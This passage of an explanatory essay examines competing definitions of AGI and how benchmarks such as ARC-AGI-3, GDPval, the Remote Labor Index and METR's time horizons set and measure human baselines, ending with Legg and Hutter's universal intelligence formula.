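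None of this establishes how much intelligence is enough for AGI. Chollet wrote that general intelligence is a spectrum and "not a binary property", and he didn't claim to have found the one true definition. ARC Prize later set a threshold by defining AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Nobody has listed those skills or settled whether to measure efficiency in attempts, data, time or energy.

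It is also unclear how to treat what a system learned before the test. Chollet wanted a fair test to assume only the knowledge that people seem to be born with, about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. He added that nobody should use such a test on AI systems that start with more knowledge than that. Taken literally, that seems to exclude every large language model, including those that ARC Prize now tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the competition, acknowledges the difficulty and describes "knowledge-dependent overfitting" as a new form of contamination.

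A benchmark can also be more useful for ruling out AGI than for establishing it. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer to work on ARC-AGI-3, says in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that people could be very confident AGI didn't exist while the benchmark remained unsolved. Now that Astra has scored 99.9% on it in one harness, that reason for confidence is gone or at least much weaker.

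*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. A doctor who has practised for 30 years may learn more slowly at 50 than she did at 20, but few patients would call her less intelligent for it.

### How one system can pass and fail

A collection of 5,000 specialised programs that together did most paid work better than people, with almost no supervision, would arguably satisfy OpenAI's charter. It would not satisfy ARC Prize's definition if none of the programs could learn a new job. A newly switched-on system that could learn any skill as quickly as a person could satisfy ARC Prize's definition before it was able to do paid work. Neither would be a Competent AGI, because the programs can't learn and the new system can't yet do much.

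These cases show that the definitions describe different but overlapping achievements. Morris and colleagues include learning new skills among the tasks for a general system, so a Competent AGI would probably do fairly well by Chollet's measure. A system better than everyone at everything, including learning, would satisfy all three definitions.

Some critics think one of the meanings has a better right to the name. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that later writers weakened it by substituting benchmark scores or economically useful work. Their complaint about benchmarks is fair, but their history is less convincing, because practical usefulness was part of the idea from the beginning. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition, which Morris and colleagues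 quote, already required systems to be usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence.

### Scoring the definitions

In June 2026, Aguilera Briones published the Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI (DAF-AGI), which evaluates definitions rather than systems. He sorts them into five families by what they count as the achievement. Three are economic substitution, capability levels and skill acquisition. Another is performance superiority, which requires a system to match or beat people across cognitive tasks. The last is psychometric parity, which includes Hendrycks and colleagues' requirement that a system have the full cognitive profile of a well-educated adult. A sixth position rejects the search for a single definition.

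He rates one example from each family on five criteria: whether competent people could agree on the outcome of a test, whether the definition requires breadth that a claimant can't adjust to suit the system, whether it makes clear if the system must act autonomously, whether it specifies whom or what the system must match, and whether it will mean the same thing in a few years.

| Family | Example rated | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear on standard | Stable |
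| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance superiority | A composite he wrote himself | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic substitution | OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Capability levels | Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychometric parity | Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
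| Skill acquisition | Chollet and ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Aguilera Briones doesn't add up the ratings, because a total would hide the disagreements he wants to expose. He separately audits who wrote each definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. OpenAI has a financial interest in both answers, since saying AGI has arrived helps it raise money and saying it hasn't limits its exposure to regulation. Its charter has no certifier and no published procedure for revision. ARC Prize does better because it is a nonprofit that runs a public competition, but its staff still design the tasks. The audit doesn't affect the ratings, because a definition can be sound even if its author has a stake in it.

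He then tests a claim he considers typical, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passes only under the performance definition, and only if people accept that the chosen tasks are broad enough. It fails under the psychometric definition, which also uses a well-educated adult as the benchmark but requires parity across the whole cognitive profile, including long-term memory. It also fails under the skill-acquisition definition, and the systems rate as Emerging on DeepMind's levels. He calls the result under the economic definition indeterminate, because nobody had shown that AI could replace most labour.

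This preprint has a single author, who chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. He concedes that nobody has checked whether a second person would reach the same ratings. Some of the evidence is already old. His case under skill acquisition relies on a 2025 competition whose best entry solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and Astra's results on the next version came well after that.

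The performance family has another problem. Its example is the only one that no real person or organisation had proposed, and he wrote it without a list of tasks or a particular group of people to match. The imaginary software company, with its 300 office tasks and its median employee, would have done better on both points. The claim might also have failed under a performance definition with a broad, fixed list of tasks. His demonstration still shows that "a well-educated adult" can be a lenient standard or a demanding one, depending on whether a system must match that adult at some things or at everything.

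### One description, several verdicts

Bauschard (2026) summarised the public evidence in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, a newsletter about education, the day after Astra's launch. He saw major advances in acting independently, using computers, learning quickly, sustaining a line of reasoning and building models of unfamiliar worlds. He didn't see evidence that Astra could reliably match human intelligence across "the full range of real life", invent things in an open-ended way, or beat people at "most economically valuable work". The summary is one commentator's and predates OpenAI's newer models, but it is balanced enough to show how the definitions work.

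Under the charter's definition, AGI remains unproven. The advances in independent action support the "highly autonomous" part of that definition, but the last gap Bauschard identifies is almost word for word the part that OpenAI would still have to demonstrate. Without that evidence, it is unclear whether Astra would pass a broad test of paid work.

Under DeepMind's levels, Astra is at least an Emerging AGI. Whether it is Competent depends on how it ranks against skilled adults, which the description doesn't give. Its lack of open-ended invention matters little at the Competent level, because the median skilled adult invents little. The gap in "the full range of real life" may matter less than it seems, since some of real life is physical and the levels don't require physical ability. It is reasonable to suspect that Astra is close to Competent, but the description isn't enough to prove it.

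The evidence on skill acquisition is mixed. Chollet wanted to measure quick learning, and the AGI Society notes ARC Prize's finding that Astra used fewer actions than the median human baseline. That is strong evidence of quick learning in unfamiliar games. But ARC Prize's definition covers any skill a human can acquire, and the description of Astra is inconclusive at best about whether it meets that standard.

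Astra meets a loose performance definition if the chosen tasks are computer use and puzzle games. It also qualifies under the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who cares mainly about generality, but so do its predecessors from 2023. Bauschard's own verdict was "Proto-AGI". These verdicts differ even though everyone accepted the same facts.

### Will the argument ever end?

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy, over which competent and well-informed people disagree endlessly. Aguilera Briones explains that people use such words to describe something and praise it at once, so more evidence can't settle who is using them correctly, and thinks "intelligence" is at least partly like this. When the Microsoft team announced "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, people largely agreed about what the model had done and argued about whether it counted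 as AGI.

Even the most mathematical definition, Chollet's, includes a function that assigns a value to skill at each task, and he calls this function subjective. Someone has to decide, for example, whether composing music matters more than filing taxes, because these values can't be derived from complexity theory.

Aguilera Briones doesn't claim that AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, and he leaves open whether the rival parties share an exemplar, a case they all accept as genuine. The human mind looks like a good candidate, since nearly every definition refers to it. The parties differ in what they admire about it, such as the work it does, its breadth, or how quickly it learns.

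The dispute may still not be as endless as Gallie's theory suggests. It depends on jagged systems, which satisfy some definitions and not others, and would matter much less if one system satisfied them all. People can also agree on a convention before then. Morris and colleagues modelled their levels on the standard levels of driving automation, which let regulators and carmakers discuss self-driving cars clearly without first settling what "driving" is. Gallie's theory is therefore a good reason to doubt that the next benchmark result will end the dispute, but it doesn't show that a convention is impossible.

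### Could people just drop the word?

A more drastic solution is to stop asking whether a system is AGI and report its abilities one by one. The strongest critics of a shared definition in Aguilera Briones's survey are Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, who argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that a single definition may not be desirable. In their view, disputes about AGI reflect real conflicts over which abilities and futures are worth pursuing, and an official definition would conceal them. Altman expressed the same doubt more casually when he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though his company still has AGI in its mission. Chollet called it "conceptually unsound" to pursue AGI in an absolute sense, without specifying a range of tasks, but he didn't propose abandoning the term.

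Separate reporting would have improved most of the announcements since late 2025. A reader who learns that Astra excels at unfamiliar games, and that OpenAI published no result on its own test of occupational tasks, knows more than one who hears that the AGI era has begun. Developers could report separately and still use the term AGI. Morris and colleagues want developers to document the mix of levels each model reaches, and they keep AGI in level names such as Competent AGI.

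The usual reply is that some decisions need a yes or a no, such as whether a contract releases a payment or whether a regulation applies. In its charter, for example, OpenAI promises to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Nobody can estimate that chance without knowing what would count as success.

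This reply shows that people need thresholds, but the thresholds don't have to be called AGI. Gary Marcus proposed five tasks as a test, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a bug-free 10,000-line program. Two people could settle a bet on those tasks without agreeing about general intelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI have safety policies that restrict the release of a model once it reaches a specified capability, whether or not anyone considers it AGI. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once depended on AGI but no longer does.

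Existing promises that use the word "AGI", like the one in the charter, still need an interpretation. New ones would do better to name the ability they concern, because different decisions call for different thresholds. As Aguilera Briones points out, false alarms are acceptable in a rule meant to trigger safety precautions early, but not in a public verdict that AGI has arrived. A single definition would almost certainly not suit both a regulator and two companies dividing their profits.

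## Which humans must a system match, and how are they measured?

Whether a system matches people depends on which people it is compared with and what the testers measure. A program that translates better than a typical adult may be worse than nearly every professional translator, and one that matches professionals on a single page may translate a whole book worse than they do.

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of games without instructions, is a good example because ARC Prize has published the scoring rules and much of the human data.

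### What the players had to do

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of a few keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell, and then sees what has changed. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player has to explore, work out the rules, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. The designers left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They relied only on ideas that nearly everyone has, for instance that objects persist and that some pursue goals. A player can sometimes win the first level by accident, but later levels combine ideas from the earlier ones.

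ARC Prize tested people in person at a centre in San Francisco. By the paper's count, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, reports 458 participants, and its later post on GPT-6 Astra reports about 500. ARC Prize didn't select the participants for any particular skill. Each came for a 90-minute session, earned $115 to $140 plus $5 for every game solved, and had one attempt at each game. Staff prompted them to finish after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them after 30.

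About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. This is a fairly low bar, since a game that only one person in ten could solve would still have about a 26% chance of passing with ten testers. The final benchmark has 135 games. The 25 public ones are deliberately easier than the 110 private ones.

### Relative Human Action Efficiency

The scoring formula, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), counts actions in the game. A system can think for as long as it likes between moves at no cost to its score. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the system took, then

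level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

ARC Prize scores a completed level by dividing the human baseline's number of actions by the system's and squaring the result. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. ARC Prize squares the ratio because it considered 50% too generous for a system that needs twice as many actions. An unfinished level scores zero.

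The score for a game is an average of its level scores, with each level weighted by its number. ARC Prize also caps the score at the weighted share of levels completed. In a five-level game, a system that finishes only the first four can get at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15, or 66.7%, however quickly it played them. The overall score is the unweighted average of the game scores.

The published rules are slightly inconsistent about the maximum score for a level. The equation applies the 1.15 limit before squaring, which allows 132%, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 115%. The difference matters only when fast levels make up for slow ones in the same game, since no game can score above 100%.

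ARC Prize revised the formula in April 2026, a few weeks after launch. It changed the baseline on each level from the second-best player to the median player, and raised the cap on a level's score above 100%. It had found a level on which one unlucky early choice put the best possible result out of reach, so a baseline set by near-perfect play partly reflected luck. It also found that, under the old cap, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still couldn't get 100% for the game.

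ARC Prize put the net effect of the baseline change at about half a percentage point. But the AI systems of the time scored below 1%, and the baseline affects a system's score only on levels that the system finishes. The same change can have a large effect on the score of a system that finishes those levels.

### How 100% and 48% can both be true

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two people solved each game, not that any one person solved them all. If ten people try ten games, each person solves two, and every game has two solvers, then humans have solved 100% of the games, although each person solved only 20%.

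In ARC Prize's data for the 25 public games, players solved the game in 145 of 342 plays (42%). All ten people who played the easiest game solved it, but only two of the 14 who played the hardest did. Only six of the 25 games were solved by more than half of their players.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI had some interest in a low human score, because it reported the estimate alongside its own model's results on the public games, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% and 38.3% under different settings. It also didn't show the calculation. The figure is still plausible, because players who got stuck earn only partial credit for the levels they finished, and slow finishers lose marks. The average person would probably score less on the private games, which are harder.

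As the forum user momom2 pointed out, the 100% for humans and the under 1% for AI measure different things. The first is the share of games that at least two people solved, and the second is a single system's average efficiency. momom2 called the contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. That is too harsh, since ARC Prize published both its rule and the completion counts that let others criticise it. The fair comparison in March 2026 would have been something like 48% against less than 1%, still a very large gap.

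The previous version of the benchmark had the same problem. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a LessWrong post, explains that that version's "100%" also meant that at least two people had solved each task, at least in part. The post's author knew of nobody who had scored 100% on the 120 tasks used to rank AI systems.

### Leaving out the people who fail

Even after the revision, the "median player" is the median of those who completed the level. Suppose ten people try a level and six finish it, in 20, 24, 30, 36, 40 and 60 actions. The median of the finishers is 33, halfway between 30 and 36. If we rank the four who failed last, the median of all ten is 50, halfway between 40 and 60. A system that needs 45 actions therefore does worse than the median finisher but better than the median person who tried.

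ARC Prize uses the "upper median", so with an even number of finishers it takes the slower of the middle two. In this example that is 36. The table shows each rule applied to the system that needed 45 actions.

| Baseline | Human actions | System's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second-best player (ARC Prize's original rule) | 24 | 28% |
| Median of finishers | 33 | 54% |
| Upper median of finishers (current rule) | 36 | 64% |
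| Median of all ten | 50 | 115%, the maximum |
| Upper median of all ten | 60 | 115%, the maximum |

The ten people themselves would average 56% on this level under the current rule and the 115% cap. Four would score nothing, and two of the finishers would lose marks for being slow.

One practical reason to leave out people who fail is that they have no action count. If six of the ten had failed, the median person would be someone who never finished, and any system that completed the level would beat the median. Failures are also hard to interpret. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, far short of the limit, so many people evidently gave up rather than ran out of time. Participants earned $5 for each solved game and had plenty of other games to try, so giving up may have been sensible. ARC Prize excluded the sessions of a few participants it noticed rushing through the games,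 but it can't have caught every case of lost interest.

Still, the people who finish a game are a selected group, and the selection gets stronger as the game goes on, because only people who pass one level can attempt the next. In the public game su15, only three of the 13 players got beyond level 4. Those three set the human baseline for levels 5 to 9, which carry 78% of the game's weight, so the baseline is most demanding on the most heavily weighted levels.

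Even within one paper, "human level" can refer to different groups of people, measured in different ways. *VISTA* (2026), which tests AI models on several visual tasks, takes its ARC-AGI-3 baseline from those who finished. For AI GameStore, another set of games, it uses the median score of everyone who played, from a pool of 106 people recruited online. For a set of visual puzzles, it compares models with 16 adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree.

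None of this much weakens Astra's best result. In the harness that preserved its reasoning, ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the finishers' median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It beat the stricter baseline, so it would beat the more lenient one too. The choice of baseline matters more for Astra's 62.7% in the other harness, which is well short of the stricter baseline but above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. Astra was also playing the harder private games.

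Counting actions was also a choice, which the paper calls an "opinionated decision". ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra's 99.9% run on 55 games cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, so people were still far more efficient in terms of money. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that a system can match people's efficiency without forming the same ideas or revising them in the same way. That difference may not matter for a definition like ARC Prize's, which is about how efficiently a system learns, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to predict how the system will do outside the games.

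### Matching paid professionals

If a definition of AGI is based on economically valuable work, systems should be compared with people who do that work professionally, not with volunteers from the general public. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of occupational tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with at least four years of experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. The researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each. The resulting 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses and film editors.

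The professionals turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request and a finished product. In one example on the team's later conference poster, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write up a procedure for handling reservations, with screenshots. Another expert from the same occupation then compares the professional's work with the model's, without being told which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. On average each comparison took more than an hour. (The labels were hidden, but the style sometimes wasn't. Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, occasionally referred to itself by name.)

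The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, uses whole freelance projects instead. Each project consists of a client's brief, the input files, and the work a freelancer delivered. Many involve design, animation, video, architecture or software. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

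The two benchmarks appeared within weeks of each other, so their first results make a fair comparison.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sample | 220 of the 1,320 tasks | 240 projects |
| Median human time | 5 hours | About 11.5 hours |
| Best system in 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, 47.6% wins or ties | Manus, an AI agent, 2.5% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.7% |

GPT-5 looked fairly close to a professional on GDPval and almost useless on the other measure in the same year. Much of the difference comes from the size of the work. In GDPval, the request contains all the context the model needs, and the model answers once. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that depend on specialised private software, unwritten knowledge or conversation with other people. They found that models won most often on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and less often as the tasks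 got longer. GPT-5 also did worse when they cut the requests to about 42% of their original length, leaving the model to work out some of the context.

A whole project has more parts that can go wrong, and one bad part can spoil it. If a project has ten parts and a system does each acceptably 85% of the time, it will get all ten right only about 20% of the time, assuming errors are independent. Many of the failures in the Remote Labor Index were of this kind, such as a missing file or a building that changed shape from one drawing to the next. The freelance projects also involve much more visual and audio work, where the models of 2025 were weak, so a set of freelance translations might have given a very different result.

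Models have since improved a lot on GDPval. The conference poster put the best model at roughly 74%. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are OpenAI's figures for its own benchmark, although the 2025 paper ranked a competitor first. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran GDPval tasks independently and found that Astra took 24 turns per task, against 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but fewer turns don't make the result better. The 2025 scores on the Remote Labor Index don't show how far any of these newer models would get with a whole project.

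An 84.9% score on GDPval includes ties as well as wins, yet the team treats 50% as parity. A model that wins 30% of comparisons, ties 30% and loses 40% would score 60%, even though the experts preferred the human's work more often than the model's. Counting ties hardly matters at 84.9%, because the experts preferred the human's work in only 15.1% of cases, but it matters a great deal for a score just above 50%.

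The experts are an imperfect standard too. Two graders agreed only 71% of the time. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they judged the model's work to be better in 23% of the new ratings. In about 3%, they rated it catastrophic, meaning that it could do real harm, such as a wrong diagnosis. A win rate counts such a failure as one loss, the same as a spreadsheet with minor formatting flaws, but an employer might refuse to use a system because of it.

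A win rate also doesn't translate directly into the percentiles that Google DeepMind's levels of AGI require. The GDPval professionals had strong records and had passed interviews, so they were probably above the median of their occupations. If a system beats them most of the time, that suggests a high rank on well-specified tasks, but nobody measured how the rest of each profession would have done.

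### Human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a third kind of human standard. It measures how long tasks take people, then finds the task length at which a model starts to fail. METR calls this length the model's time horizon.

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. It pays people with relevant skills to do them and averages the times of those who succeed. Then it runs the model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results, on the assumption that success becomes less likely as the human time goes up. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of the time, which comes to the same thing as

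P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k is how steeply its success falls off. The value of h is the 50% time horizon.

A model with a 50% horizon of one hour and a k of 1 has a 67% chance of success on half-hour tasks and a 33% chance on two-hour tasks. Its chance reaches 80% on 15-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. A model with the same 50% horizon and a k of 2 would have an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. The usual headline figure, the 50% horizon, is the same for both models, but the second succeeds 80% of the time on tasks twice as long. The first model's numbers are close to those METR gave in 2025 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about an hour at 50% and about 15 minutes at 80%.

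Few employers would keep someone who failed at half of their tasks, and many would not be happy with an 80% success rate. If the curve with a k of 1 still held at 99%, the same model would reach that rate only on tasks that take a person about 36 seconds. METR prefers the 50% threshold partly because it can estimate that horizon more reliably. Estimating a 99% horizon would require a very large number of short tasks with no grading mistakes.

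A model's time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though people often misread it as how long the model can work by itself. A model with a one-hour horizon may take four minutes to finish a task that takes a person an hour, or it may work on the task all night and fail.

The measured length of a task also depends on who does it. METR's testers know the field but are new to the project. On a set of tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, so a fix that takes a maintainer one hour could count as a task of five hours or more. A company may therefore overestimate a model with a five-hour horizon if it pictures half a day of work by one of its own engineers rather than by a capable newcomer.

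Like ARC Prize, METR leaves out the people who failed. Those who succeeded were probably faster than the others would have been with more time, so the recorded times are likely too short for a typical skilled person, which would make the model's horizon too short as well. Both omissions make the AI system look somewhat worse.

The longest tasks are the hardest to time. To time a 40-hour task, METR would need to pay several specialists for a week each, and some of them would fail. It has measured human times for only a few of its long tasks and uses estimates for the rest. If a task that METR puts at 16 hours takes a person only eight, a model that completes it gets credit for twice as much human work as it did. Because the collection has so few long tasks, a few such errors could shift a strong model's horizon considerably, while a weaker model whose horizon is half an hour would be almost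 unaffected.

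## Can systems of different design take the same test?

Nearly all human test-takers can see, move and follow spoken instructions. AI systems may have much less in common. Suppose three developers each claim AGI. One has an agent built on a language model, which reads and writes text. Another has a robot that starts with almost no knowledge and learns from experience, roughly as Integral AI describes its own. The third has a hybrid symbolic system, in which a neural network recognises objects and a separate program reasons about them with explicit facts and rules. To give all three systems the same test, a judge asks each to run a greenhouse for a month by working its valves, vents and lamps.

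### What the judge has to hold constant

The systems take in information in different forms. The agent needs a written description, the robot needs a camera and something to grip, and the symbolic program needs a list of facts such as "valve 3 is open". Someone has to write the software that converts information about the greenhouse into each form, and that software can do part of the task being tested. If the list of facts includes "the tomatoes are wilting", the symbolic program doesn't have to detect the wilting itself. The judge could require every system to use the same camera feed and motor commands, but then a system might fail because it had never handled camera images, even if it understood plants well.

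*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) proposes an ordinary computer as the common interface. In its "Turing-AGI Test", a judge designs several days of work, such as training for a call centre and then taking calls. The AI system has to do the work as well as a skilled person, using a web browser and video calls. This format suits the language-model agent very well, but it would test little of the robot's ability to handle objects.

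The systems also have to work out what the judge wants. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that experimenters can't explain a task to an animal, so they reward it with food when it does the right thing. An animal may then score low only because it never worked out the task. Written instructions would favour the language-model agent, while a reward signal would favour the robot.

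A system's speed matters in some environments and not in others. In September 2026, three researchers connected language models to the controls of a Toyota Corolla and asked them to drive a marked course in a car park. Playtech's *Cercetătorii au lăsat GPT-6 Astra, Grok și Claude să conducă o mașină* reports that only GPT-6 Astra finished the course of about 150 metres, on its second attempt, at an average of 1.5 km/h. That is far too slow for traffic, but a system that slow might manage a greenhouse well, because tomato plants take days to die. The judge can pause the environment while a system thinks, as ARC-AGI-3 does, or let it keep running, and this choice could determine whether the system does well or badly.

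Prior knowledge is harder to equalise. The language model has probably read thousands of pages about gardening, and engineers may have typed botanical rules into the symbolic system. The judge can't delete this knowledge, but could invent plants with strange needs so that it would be little help. Whether that is fairer depends on the definition of AGI. It suits ARC Prize's definition, which is about learning, better than one based on doing a job, because an employer doesn't care where a gardener's knowledge came from.

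The amount of practice can reverse a ranking. Legg and Hutter describe an agent that quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every round. A second agent spends 80 rounds exploring, averaging 0.2 per round, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36. The second catches up at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds it leads by 936 to 900. A judge who gives both systems equal practice therefore still has to choose how much, and that choice can favor one of them. It is also unclear whether to count attempts or hours, since a robot may need an hour for a trial that a software agent can run in simulation in a second.

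### Equal scores, unequal ability

Even a test with identical conditions may not measure the same thing in each system. Psychologists call the missing property measurement invariance. A test has it if people or systems with the same ability have the same chance of getting any given score, whatever group they belong to:

P(score | ability, kind of system) = P(score | ability)

Once we know how able a system is, knowing what kind of system it is should not help us predict its score. If it does, two systems with equal scores may differ in ability.

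An IQ score doesn't mean the same thing for a program as it does for a person. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that got roughly average human scores on several IQ tests. Legg and Hutter cite it when they observe that a machine could obtain a respectable IQ score and be "next to useless" at anything else. Using the tests to measure intelligence assumes that the test taker is more than a collection of methods for answering IQ questions. That assumption is safe for people, because decades of psychological data show that someone who can continue number series and complete analogies can usually learn a job as well. Sanghi and Dowe's program could answer such questions but had no ability to learn a job.

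In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to evaluate their systems with IQ tests, partly because feats such as winning at chess or the quiz show *Jeopardy!* are so specific. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) agreed that such feats are too specific but disagreed with using IQ tests instead.

A recent example comes from RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated robot tasks. Astra briefly had the highest average score, ahead of models built specially for robots. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that it did very well on tasks that need some book learning, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, and struggled with precise movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The best specialised models had the opposite strengths, so a laboratory that needs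 tubes racked would probably be better served by one of them, despite its lower average. Two systems with the same average could therefore be good at almost entirely different tasks, and adding a couple more precision tasks to the benchmark might have moved Astra out of first place.

A test can also underrate a system. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* contrasts Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unconscious cues, with test-takers who look stupid only because the procedure is unfamiliar or they can't perceive the materials properly. The symbolic system might do badly for the same reasons if the judge made it use the robot's camera.

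Psychologists can check a test for invariance by giving it to thousands of people in each group and looking for questions that one group finds unusually hard compared with others who have the same overall score. This is much less feasible for the greenhouse test, since there may be only one robot of its kind. The judge could instead check whether each system's score predicts how well it does at other tasks, such as running a fish farm. If it does for the agent but not for the robot, the same score means different things for the two systems.

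### A formula for any kind of system

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that would work for humans, flies, robots and programs without a body. They treat everything a system might face as an "environment". The environment sends an observation and a reward, the system replies with an action, and the exchange repeats. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the player guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one. If they are biased, an intelligent player notices and changes the guess.

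They define the universal intelligence of a system as its expected reward across all such environments, with more weight on the simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Υ (upsilon) | The system's universal intelligence |
| π | The system, described by how likely it is to take each action given everything that has happened so far |
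| μ | One environment, described by how likely it is to send each observation and reward |
| E | All environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never total more than 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that system π can expect in environment μ |
| K(μ) | The environment's algorithmic complexity (H in Chollet's formulas), or the length in bits of the shortest program for it |
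| Σ | The sum over all the environments |

Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Suppose there were only two environments, a maze with a complexity of 3 bits and a card game with a complexity of 5. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. A system with an expected reward of 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game would score 0.9/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.116. A system with those two rewards swapped would score about 0.041.

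Unequal weighting is unavoidable, because equal weights on infinitely many environments cannot add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward the use of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the data should be preferred. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits those four numbers just as well and gives 58, but 58 would count as a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

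*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection matters because the weights strongly affect the score. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, or 125 characters of computer text, has a weight of 2^(−1000), so running a greenhouse would add almost nothing to the score compared with guessing coins.

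Nobody can compute the score exactly, and faster computers won't change that. To find K, someone would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those programs may run for a very long time before they produce anything, while others never will, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell them apart. A tester who has found a 50-bit program for an environment knows that its complexity is at most 50 bits, but usually can't prove that no 40-bit program would do. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can keep getting closer to the answer, but nobody can be sure it has reached it.

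The score also depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language the tester uses to measure program length. A maze may have a short description in a language with built-in grid commands and a long one in a language designed for card games. Legg and Hutter reply that switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other, and that this number is small for reasonable machines. But even 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about 1,000. In the example above, the two systems' scores would swap on a machine where the maze took 5 bits and the card game 3.

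In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any system a computer could run, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as you like. Two rival developers could in principle each choose a machine on which their own system scored higher, so Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't provide a neutral scale for systems that fall far short of the ideal system that maximises it. The formula is still useful in theory, and *From AGI to ASI* treats that ideal system as the endpoint of machine intelligence.

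### The anytime intelligence test

Legg and Hutter suggested that a practical test could use a sample of environments and a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate. One candidate, by Leonid Levin, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. By that measure, a 10-bit program that needs 2^40 steps has a complexity of 50, while a 30-bit program that needs 2^10 steps has a complexity of 40.

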